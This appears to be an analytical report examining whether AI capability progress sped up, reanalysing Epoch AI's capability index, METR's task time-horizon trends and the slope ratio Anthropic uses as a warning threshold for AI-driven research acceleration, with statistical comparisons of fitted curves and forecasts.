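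The straight line therefore fails, but only narrowly, and the calculation wrongly assumes that errors are independent and equal in size. The 90% interval is 27 points wide for the first record-holder, DeepMind's Gopher, and 7 points wide for the last, Gemini 3 Pro. Errors also carry forward in a series of records, so they aren't independent, which should raise the cutoff further.

We rebuilt the 17 points from Epoch's table of scores and added the smooth curve that Epoch left out. Our rebuilt series gives the same AIC and BIC for the single line as Epoch's. In the last column, we count the break date as three parameters instead of one, which is the penalty that Boldea and Hall report.

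| Curve | Squared error | AIC | BIC | BIC, date counted as three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Two lines that meet | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

In the quadratic, growth rises steadily from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The quadratic ranks second of the three curves on AIC and on Epoch's BIC, and first in the last column. Converting the scores into weights gives a sudden bend a probability of 62% with Epoch's BIC, 43% with AICc (AIC corrected for short series) and 9% if the date counts as three parameters. The probability that growth sped up at all, suddenly or smoothly, is 89%, 80% and 74% respectively. These figures assume that the three curves were equally likely to begin with and that no other curve deserves any weight.

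### The records of 2026

Models released since Epoch's analysis provide a better test. We can extend the three fitted curves without refitting them and compare them with the new records. The scores up to June come from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, and the November score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| New record | Score | Single line | Two lines that meet | Quadratic |
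|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 174 | 161.5 | 169.4 | 171.1 |

The single line was too low every time, by 3 points in February and by more than 12 in November. This is the strongest evidence that one straight line does not fit growth both before 2024 and since, because nobody could have chosen the curve to fit these scores.

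Up to June, the other two curves differ by at most half a point, and both forecast well. The quadratic came closer in November but still missed by 3 points. Bogaart and colleagues call the November score "just one data point", and it is at the edge of the range Epoch projected in September.

Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index. The change moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but individual models can move further. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November newsletter. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) also points out that a perfect score implies unlimited capability on a logistic curve. An analyst therefore has to replace it with a slightly lower score, and the choice of replacement affects the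 strongest models most.

### How much depends on GPT-4

Before April 2024, the record rose in jumps rather than in a straight line. It went from 104 to 110 in the seven weeks after Gopher, reached 118.6 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and 125.8 with GPT-4 a year later, then barely moved until the following spring. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the two-piece line's squared error.

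Epoch says that its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023. They also hold in our rebuilt series, where dropping those models makes the bend look far more convincing. With the 13 remaining records and a bend at the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, F rises to 41. The squared error is 26 with the bend, compared with 64 for a quadratic and 134 for a single line.

However, only one model, GPT-4, now lies before the bend. The other 12 records follow a single line that rises by 16 points a year. Extended back to March 2023, that line reaches 112, 14 points below GPT-4's score. Without GPT-4, the series since 2023 has no early slope to compare with the later one. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* describes GPT-4's stay at the top of the index as a record run.

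This history fits two accounts. The frontier may have advanced slowly for two years and then sped up, since the record rose by only about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been an early leap, after which the record stood still while other models caught up. From Gopher to GPT-4, the record rose by 17 points a year, slightly faster than it has since April 2024. Choosing between these accounts depends mainly on whether Gopher or GPT-3.5 is the better starting point, and both scores are very uncertain, with intervals of 82 to 110 for Gopher and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5.

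Benchmark progress in 2024 can fairly be described as nearly twice as fast as in the previous two years, but the evidence that it was faster than ever before is much weaker.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI carried out the comparison with smooth curves that its first analysis had lacked. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
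- an index of mathematical ability, built from answers to individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, after adjusting for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is out of reach

It fitted eight curves to each measure. Five are the linear, piecewise linear, quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic forms introduced earlier, except that the piecewise form could be replaced by a single line if that gave a better BIC. Two more, a power law and a line with an added t·ln(t) term, accelerate smoothly. The last, the "reasoning split", fits one line to reasoning models and a separate, unconnected line to all others.

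Epoch prepared each measure in four ways. One used the record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the score flat between records and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

Epoch then scored the curves by expanding-window validation. The first training window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch calculated errors at five distances into the future. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the next six months. To test how easily each ranking could change, it dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series for daily data. It counted a curve as near-best if the curve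 beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials.

Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it followed any particular curve.

A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, which has few early scores. Every WeirdML forecast started in January 2025 or later, after reasoning models had arrived, so the forecasts can show only that progress continued through 2025 and early 2026 without departing from its earlier line.

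The three positive results draw on overlapping data. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the ECI, including FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which also supply much of the mathematics index. The measures also largely cover the same models over the same two years. They are best read as three measurements of the same acceleration, and a fault in how the tests set their scales could affect more than one of them.

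### Is the reasoning split a test?

The piecewise line and the reasoning split both allow the slope to change, and the split also allows a jump in level. The date of the change is estimated from the data in the piecewise line but comes from externally supplied labels in the split. If those labels are right, the split should forecast better because the date doesn't have to be estimated.

But the labels also rely on hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 knew that a new kind of model would arrive in September. Fitting a line to reasoning models also requires at least two of them, and the second to set an ECI record, o1, came out in December 2024. Using the split to forecast the next record requires knowing which kind of model will set it. The split's success therefore shows that the labels organise the data well, not that an analyst could have predicted the change.

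The September 2026 update relies on the same split. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models, and its rate of 6 points a year for other models is based on 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models.

For simplicity, Epoch counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two kinds therefore overlap for only five and a half months, and only two of the 13 reasoning records date from those months. For the rest of the period, sorting by type is the same as sorting by date. If the whole field had sped up in early 2025 for some unrelated reason, the change would have been wrongly attributed to reasoning models.

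A fairer test compares reasoning and non-reasoning models that are otherwise similar. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it 25 days later, and R1 scores 6.6 points more. Of the two versions of Qwen3-235B that Alibaba released in July 2025, the one that reasons at length scores 144.8 and the one that answers directly scores 139.0. The "Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores only 1 point more than the standard version. These pairs are good evidence that reasoning produces a level shift of several points, though the size varies between models. They can't show whether reasoning models also improve faster.

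The evidence for a faster slope is weaker, because the comparison again depends heavily on GPT-4. The other nine non-reasoning record-setters, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, lie close to a line that rises by 10.8 points a year. Including GPT-4 lowers the slope to 6.4. The nine-model line also comes close to the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model released in July 2025. It predicts 141.3 for that month, and Kimi K2 scored 140.6. Epoch's own line for non-reasoning models predicts only 137.9.

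Measured from February 2024, reasoning models have improved about 1.3 times as fast as other models did, rather than 2.2 times. Much of the 2024 speed-up had begun before any company released a reasoning model. Epoch's first analysis is consistent with this, since its 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August, more than three weeks before o1-mini's release. But it isn't independent confirmation, because a fit whose lines must meet can place the bend months before a jump in the data. The arrival of reasoning models could therefore have pulled the estimated date back towards April.

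Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports a prediction made in advance, which would be more persuasive than a label applied afterwards. Ege Erdil, one of Epoch's researchers, expected progress to accelerate in 2025, partly because companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning many times over. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model.

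The index only partly supports that forecast. The record rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. Without the 4.7-point jump, the 2024 rise would be 11.8 points, so progress in 2025 roughly matched the underlying pace of 2024 and was much faster than in 2023.

The same reasoning implies that the speed-up could be temporary. A company can multiply a small budget by ten much more easily than a large one, so gains from reinforcement learning might fade as its costs catch up with those of pre-training. Something similar happened to language models when their training compute caught up with that of the largest systems in other fields. The ECI shows no such fading so far. In November 2026, more than two years after o1-mini, the record was above the reasoning trend.

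### Beyond coding and mathematics

The 59 benchmarks in the ECI cover programming and mathematics, but also chess puzzles, a complex board game, questions about obscure facts and the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, among other subjects. Even so, faster progress in a few subjects can speed up a broad index. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically.

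Progress differs even between the two favoured fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 trails Astra on the overall index but beats it in software engineering, with 167.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as software projects) and legacy question answering. The four-part version predicts held-out scores much better than a single index. In recent data, the first two abilities show no slowdown, and agentic capabilities seem to be accelerating with the latest releases.

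This split could in principle show which abilities sped up in 2024, but the data are too sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. Getting a stable answer required assuming that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap, which pulls the estimates towards steady progress. The legacy benchmarks are even less useful here, because nobody has run the eight that best define their shared ability on models released after mid-2024. They therefore contain almost no information about the period after the suspected break.

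The trend in performance at real work is harder to measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2's, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. So equal gains on the ECI need not bring equal gains in useful work. Hong tested only recent models, so the results can't show whether ability at such tasks also began to improve faster in 2024. An analyst could find out by giving the same tasks to models from 2023 and early 2024.

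## Did the length of tasks AI can complete start growing faster?

The length of tasks that leading AI models can complete has doubled about every three and a half months since mid-2024, roughly twice the pace METR first reported. Results from models released since that report confirm the speed-up. The evidence on when it began and what form it took is much weaker.

### From task results to a trend

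Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

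Each AI model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using a formula that METR set out in a note of March 2026:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if the 50% horizon is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

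In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight trend line and converts the slope into a doubling time. Only this stage uses release dates, and each model supplies a single point, even though it was tested on hundreds of tasks. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR puts the usual error in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction.

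### How the first forecast fared

Across 13 models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues wrote that growth might have accelerated in 2024, but they had few models from that period. When they left out the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate.

They projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. We can test the trend on later models by extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and has a horizon of about 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. The table also shows a four-month doubling time, which is close to the estimate at the time based on the few models released since 2024.

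| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours | 5.3–66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 hours | 25 hours | about a working week | – |

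The first two estimates predate a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) and is based on the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026.

The seven-month trend was too low every time, by a factor of two for GPT-5 and about six for GPT-6 Astra. It fell below the interval for each of the first three models, though only narrowly for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The four-month trend was closer, but by 2026 it was also too low.

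Forecasters who knew about the possible acceleration also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra, released with months of the year left, has a horizon of a working week, which is close to the forecast's 80th percentile.

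A bolder forecast, by contrast, had overestimated the pace of progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes earlier arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

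The horizon would stay ahead of the old trend even if growth slowed. A working month is about two doublings from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2027. If growth fell back to one doubling every seven months, it would reach a month in late 2027, still a year before the start of Kwa and colleagues' range.

### A new set of tasks changes the rate

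In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times:

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run trend didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the models before GPT-4. But the trend since 2024 became 23% steeper, raising estimated growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year, even though the AI models were the same.

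Most of this came from changes at the two ends of the recent series. The revised suite cut the horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version by 35%, to 3.5 minutes, and of its November 2023 version by 57%, to 3.6 minutes. It raised GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower scores for GPT-4 make a bend look sharper because GPT-4 sits near the end of the slow stretch and the start of the fast one. The revised suite also shows almost no change between the two GPT-4 versions, whereas the original showed the horizon rising from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes.

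METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two columns cover slightly different sets of models. It attributes the faster trend to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall. The 95% intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap widely, at 129 to 211 days for the original suite and 107 to 161 for the revised one. Even so, changing the tasks made a 20-day difference, so small differences between published doubling times are poor evidence of a change in pace.

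### The suite runs out of hard tasks

The revision raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. With the extra tasks, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

Within weeks of the improvement, new models were again too capable for the suite to measure precisely. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times its estimate, and no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. METR added no more models to that chart after its May 2026 warning about horizons above 16 hours.

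The November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses more open-ended and much longer tasks. According to Faisal, it puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The increase from January's 89 days does not necessarily indicate a slowdown, because METR's previous change of tasks produced a gap about as large. The original suite gave 109 days for models since 2024.

The trend may not apply to some of the new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from a single date, so they can't show whether models are improving more slowly at such work or merely started from a lower level.

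### Could the modelling have produced the speed-up?

METR's March 2026 note examines how much the estimates depend on statistical choices. It followed the discovery that a penalty in the logistic fit had mistakenly made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which slightly exaggerated growth.

The note then tries other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so the fewest hard tasks to constrain it:

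| Change | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves relating task length to success | Down by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only | Down 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | Down about 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in task length | Down about 30%, with 0–60% possible |

The drop when only private tasks are counted comes almost entirely from excluding a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate near the top of the range.

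Errors in task length matter because the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. To correct for these errors, METR adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise, which explains the wide range.

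No single one of these changes restores the old trend. Opus 4.6's horizon would have to be about 3.1 hours, 74% lower than estimated, to fit a seven-month doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the reductions of 35%, 40% and 30% multiplied, they would lower it by 73%, which is almost enough. But their combined effect is probably smaller, because all three partly reflect the same shortage of hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra's result on a longer suite also makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 was barely above the old trend.

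An error that changes every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. If the estimates of how long tasks take humans were all double the true values, every time horizon would be doubled too, and the line on a logarithmic chart would be higher but no steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effects of uncertain human times, failed human attempts and guessed task lengths. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

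An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look too short and growth too slow. METR raises a similar concern in its note on limitations: it lacks human times for most long tasks, which could lead it to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. For such an error to account for the whole speed-up through Opus 4.6, METR would have to have overestimated the length of 12-hour tasks by a factor of about four relative to one-hour tasks. Individual estimates are sometimes that far off, but nearly all of them would have to err in the same direction.

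In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models and used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

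Leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when the suspected break occurred. Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results counts against the flat stretch as the explanation. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship across all task lengths, so the flat stretch barely affects its estimates. The published series behaves more like a general ability score expressed in hours, and the bend appears in that score too. Correcting the horizons for the flat stretch would make them climb even faster through that range.

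### When did the pace change?

METR's estimates on the original suite allow a simple comparison of three periods, using only the models at either end:

| Period | Horizon at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o, March 2023 to May 2024 | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | 18 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to February 2025 | 9.2 to 56 minutes | 3.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, to November 2025 | 56 to 289 minutes | 3.8 months |

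Over the first two periods together, the horizon doubled every seven months. Extending the old trend from GPT-4 gives 55 minutes for February 2025, and METR measured 56. When Kwa and colleagues published their paper, the fast growth of 2024 could have been a recovery from a slow year. A recovery should have ended once the horizon returned to the old trend, but growth continued at almost the same pace. Most of the evidence for a lasting change therefore comes from models released after the paper.

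The slow year also explains why estimates of the doubling time vary with the period they cover. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Those figures place most of the speed-up in 2025, but the 2024 figure includes the slow months before GPT-4o.

A forum analysis posted on LessWrong applied a formal comparison to the record-setting models. It fitted a single line and two joined lines to the logarithm of the horizon, and BIC favoured the joined lines. The analyst then removed a random fifth of the models, refitted the lines, and repeated this thousands of times to see how far the break date moved:

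| Percentile | Estimated break |
|---|---|
| 5th | January 2023 |
| 25th | February 2024 |
| 50th | April 2024 |
| 75th | May 2024 |
| 95th | May 2024 |

More than half of the estimated dates for the bend fall within a few months in early 2024, almost none come later, and some come more than a year earlier. Few models set records in 2023 and early 2024, so removing one can make the estimated date much earlier. The spread of dates understates the uncertainty because any two samples share most of their models. For a well-behaved estimate, the range would be about twice as wide under standard theory.

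The median matches the April 2024 break that Epoch AI found in its capability index. That break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the time-horizon series, several models that don't reason at length also lie on the faster trend line.

An April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, though, because fitting two joined lines to data with a jump can put the bend months before the jump. The forum analyst found that separate lines for reasoning and other models also fitted well. Epoch AI's cross-validation favoured that split too, but several smooth curves scored almost as well.

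Another explanation is that companies began using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for a model of its kind. Better-chosen training data could also have helped, but it would more likely have caused a gradual acceleration. Training on human preferences is an unlikely explanation because OpenAI's InstructGPT already used it in 2022.

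The forum test compared a two-piece line only with a single straight line. A second forum analysis added a quadratic, and AIC ranked the two-piece line first, the quadratic second and the single line last. The two-piece line bends in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April 2024 for the 80% horizon. These dates are not independent, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

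### Four curves that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's data using four curves to address a different question, the shape of growth since the suspected break. Its main dataset, the revised suite, begins at roughly the time of that break.

The reanalysis replaces METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model. The model estimates the difficulty of each task, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and at the same time fits a curve for how AI ability changes with release date. Uncertainty about the tasks therefore carries through to the forecast. The four candidate curves are a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling.

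The reanalysis compared the curves by estimating how well each predicts a result left out of the fit. The total scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. But leaving out single results is a weak test of a growth curve. A model's other results still show how capable it is, so the test is much easier than forecasting the next model.

The forecasts are far apart. One milestone is a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with AI that can fully automate coding:

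| Curve | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reaches that point, and none of the intervals accounts for the differences between the curves. The reanalysis also treats human completion times as exact, which it says makes its intervals too narrow.

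In the straight-line fit, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The power law could represent either accelerating or slowing growth, and acceleration fitted the data better.

When the reanalysis added older models from the original suite, a kink appeared that a single smooth curve did not fit well. The four curves scored within about 3 points of one another, which shows only that none fit much better than the rest. The reanalysis did not fit a two-piece line, so it doesn't show whether a line with a break would fit better. In a reply, a METR researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019.

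### Will the doubling time keep shrinking?

The main theoretical argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR calls this a good argument in its note on limitations. Forecasters such as Lifland and Jurkovic also argue that skills learned on long tasks carry over to still longer ones.

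The end-point argument does not show when the doubling time would start to shrink. The doubling time could stay constant for years first. METR notes that in one prominent forecasting model, changing how quickly each doubling gets easier moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

Nguyen and Fithian's work also suggests that the horizon's growth could change pace even if ability improves steadily. If AI finds month-long tasks hardly more difficult than week-long ones, difficulty will be nearly flat over that range, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could then carry the true horizon from a week to a month, and growth in hours would be superexponential. If difficulty instead rises unusually fast with length, the horizon would grow more slowly.

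Past data offer some evidence against strong curvature. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. In a discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, and Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour in February 2026. That curve was too steep, though a gentler one could still be right.

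Others expected growth to return to the old pace of doubling every seven months once the quick gains from expanding reinforcement learning ran out. Some saw signs of this in the 80% horizon after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to just over an hour, doubling about every six months. The 50% horizon had a doubling time of under four months over the same period.

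The gap may come from the logistic curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 almost doubled to over two hours. With that figure, the doubling time of the 80% horizon is also just under four months. The comparison is rough because o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes comes from the original suite, but it removes most of the reason to think growth had slowed.

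Another objection is that the speed-up may not extend to work outside the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of the 80% horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, and METR itself has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated METR trend. If that continues, the speed-up may be largely confined to tasks that a computer can check, but four months at one company is too short a record to establish this.

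## Has progress at one company, Anthropic, sped up since late 2025?

Anthropic's models have very probably improved faster since late 2025 than in the year and a half before. METR estimates they have improved 1.9 times as fast, but other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Part of the rise may be a one-time jump to a larger class of model. The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold.

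### A doubling as a warning

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on its models. One risk they cover is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the threshold for this risk in version 3.1 of the policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it causes "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress" by automating research. The card describes the second condition as roughly "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

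The wording has since changed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the version in force since July 2026 as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from computing power or other inputs. Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic can declare the threshold met before it has observed a doubling. Using the fastest earlier rate keeps an unusually slow period from serving as the baseline.

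Anthropic started using the slope of a capability index partly because its other evidence was no longer informative. Mythos Preview and the models just before it already beat the human thresholds on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to rule anything out. One of 18 staff surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. METR had criticised the small sample and the framing of a similar survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and had asked for more leading indicators.

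Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if capabilities as a whole aren't improving faster, AI can't be speeding them up, and if they are, the cause still has to be found. But the slope could stay the same despite a speed-up from AI if something else slowed down at the same time, and a short data series can miss a real change for months.

### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

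The AECI is Anthropic's adaptation of the public index, the ECI, and uses the same statistical method, item response theory. In April 2026 it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable.

To compute the slope ratio, Anthropic kept the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and dropped any model that didn't set a company record. It then fitted two straight lines, with the slope changing at a chosen model. It repeated this with the slope change at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

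Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score imprecise. The published error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap heavily, so the error bars are probably about half as wide as they should be.

Anthropic also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looked like a break when it first came out.

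### The bend at Mythos Preview

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one model more than doubled the ratio, although the scores hadn't changed.

A short calculation shows why. Let the earlier trend rise by b points a year, and suppose a single new model arrives a time τ after the break, g points above that trend. The new line has to climb bτ + g in that time, so

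slope ratio = 1 + g/(bτ)

When τ is small, even a modest gap produces a very large ratio. Anthropic's trend through Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. The table also shows the results if Mythos Preview's true score was 2 points lower or higher.

| Time from break to new model | Gap of 3.8 points | Gap of 5.8 points | Gap of 7.8 points |
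|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (break at Opus 4.6) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 4.5 months (break at Opus 4.5) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

These figures only approximate Anthropic's fits, which used all of its record-setting models, but they show that a ratio measured two months after a break depends mostly on one model's score. Standard break tests exclude dates this close to the end of a series for the same reason.

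The ratio also depends on the choice of release dates. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it published the card. If we dated Mythos Preview from then, but Opus 4.6 from its public release earlier that month, the gap between them would be less than four weeks and the ratio would rise much further.

The middle column also shows how a level shift can look like faster growth. If Mythos Preview was a permanent jump of 5.8 points and growth then continued at the old rate, the ratio would start at 3.6 and fall to 1.4 within a year. Only results from later models could show whether this happened or the growth rate changed lastingly, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the new trend would continue.

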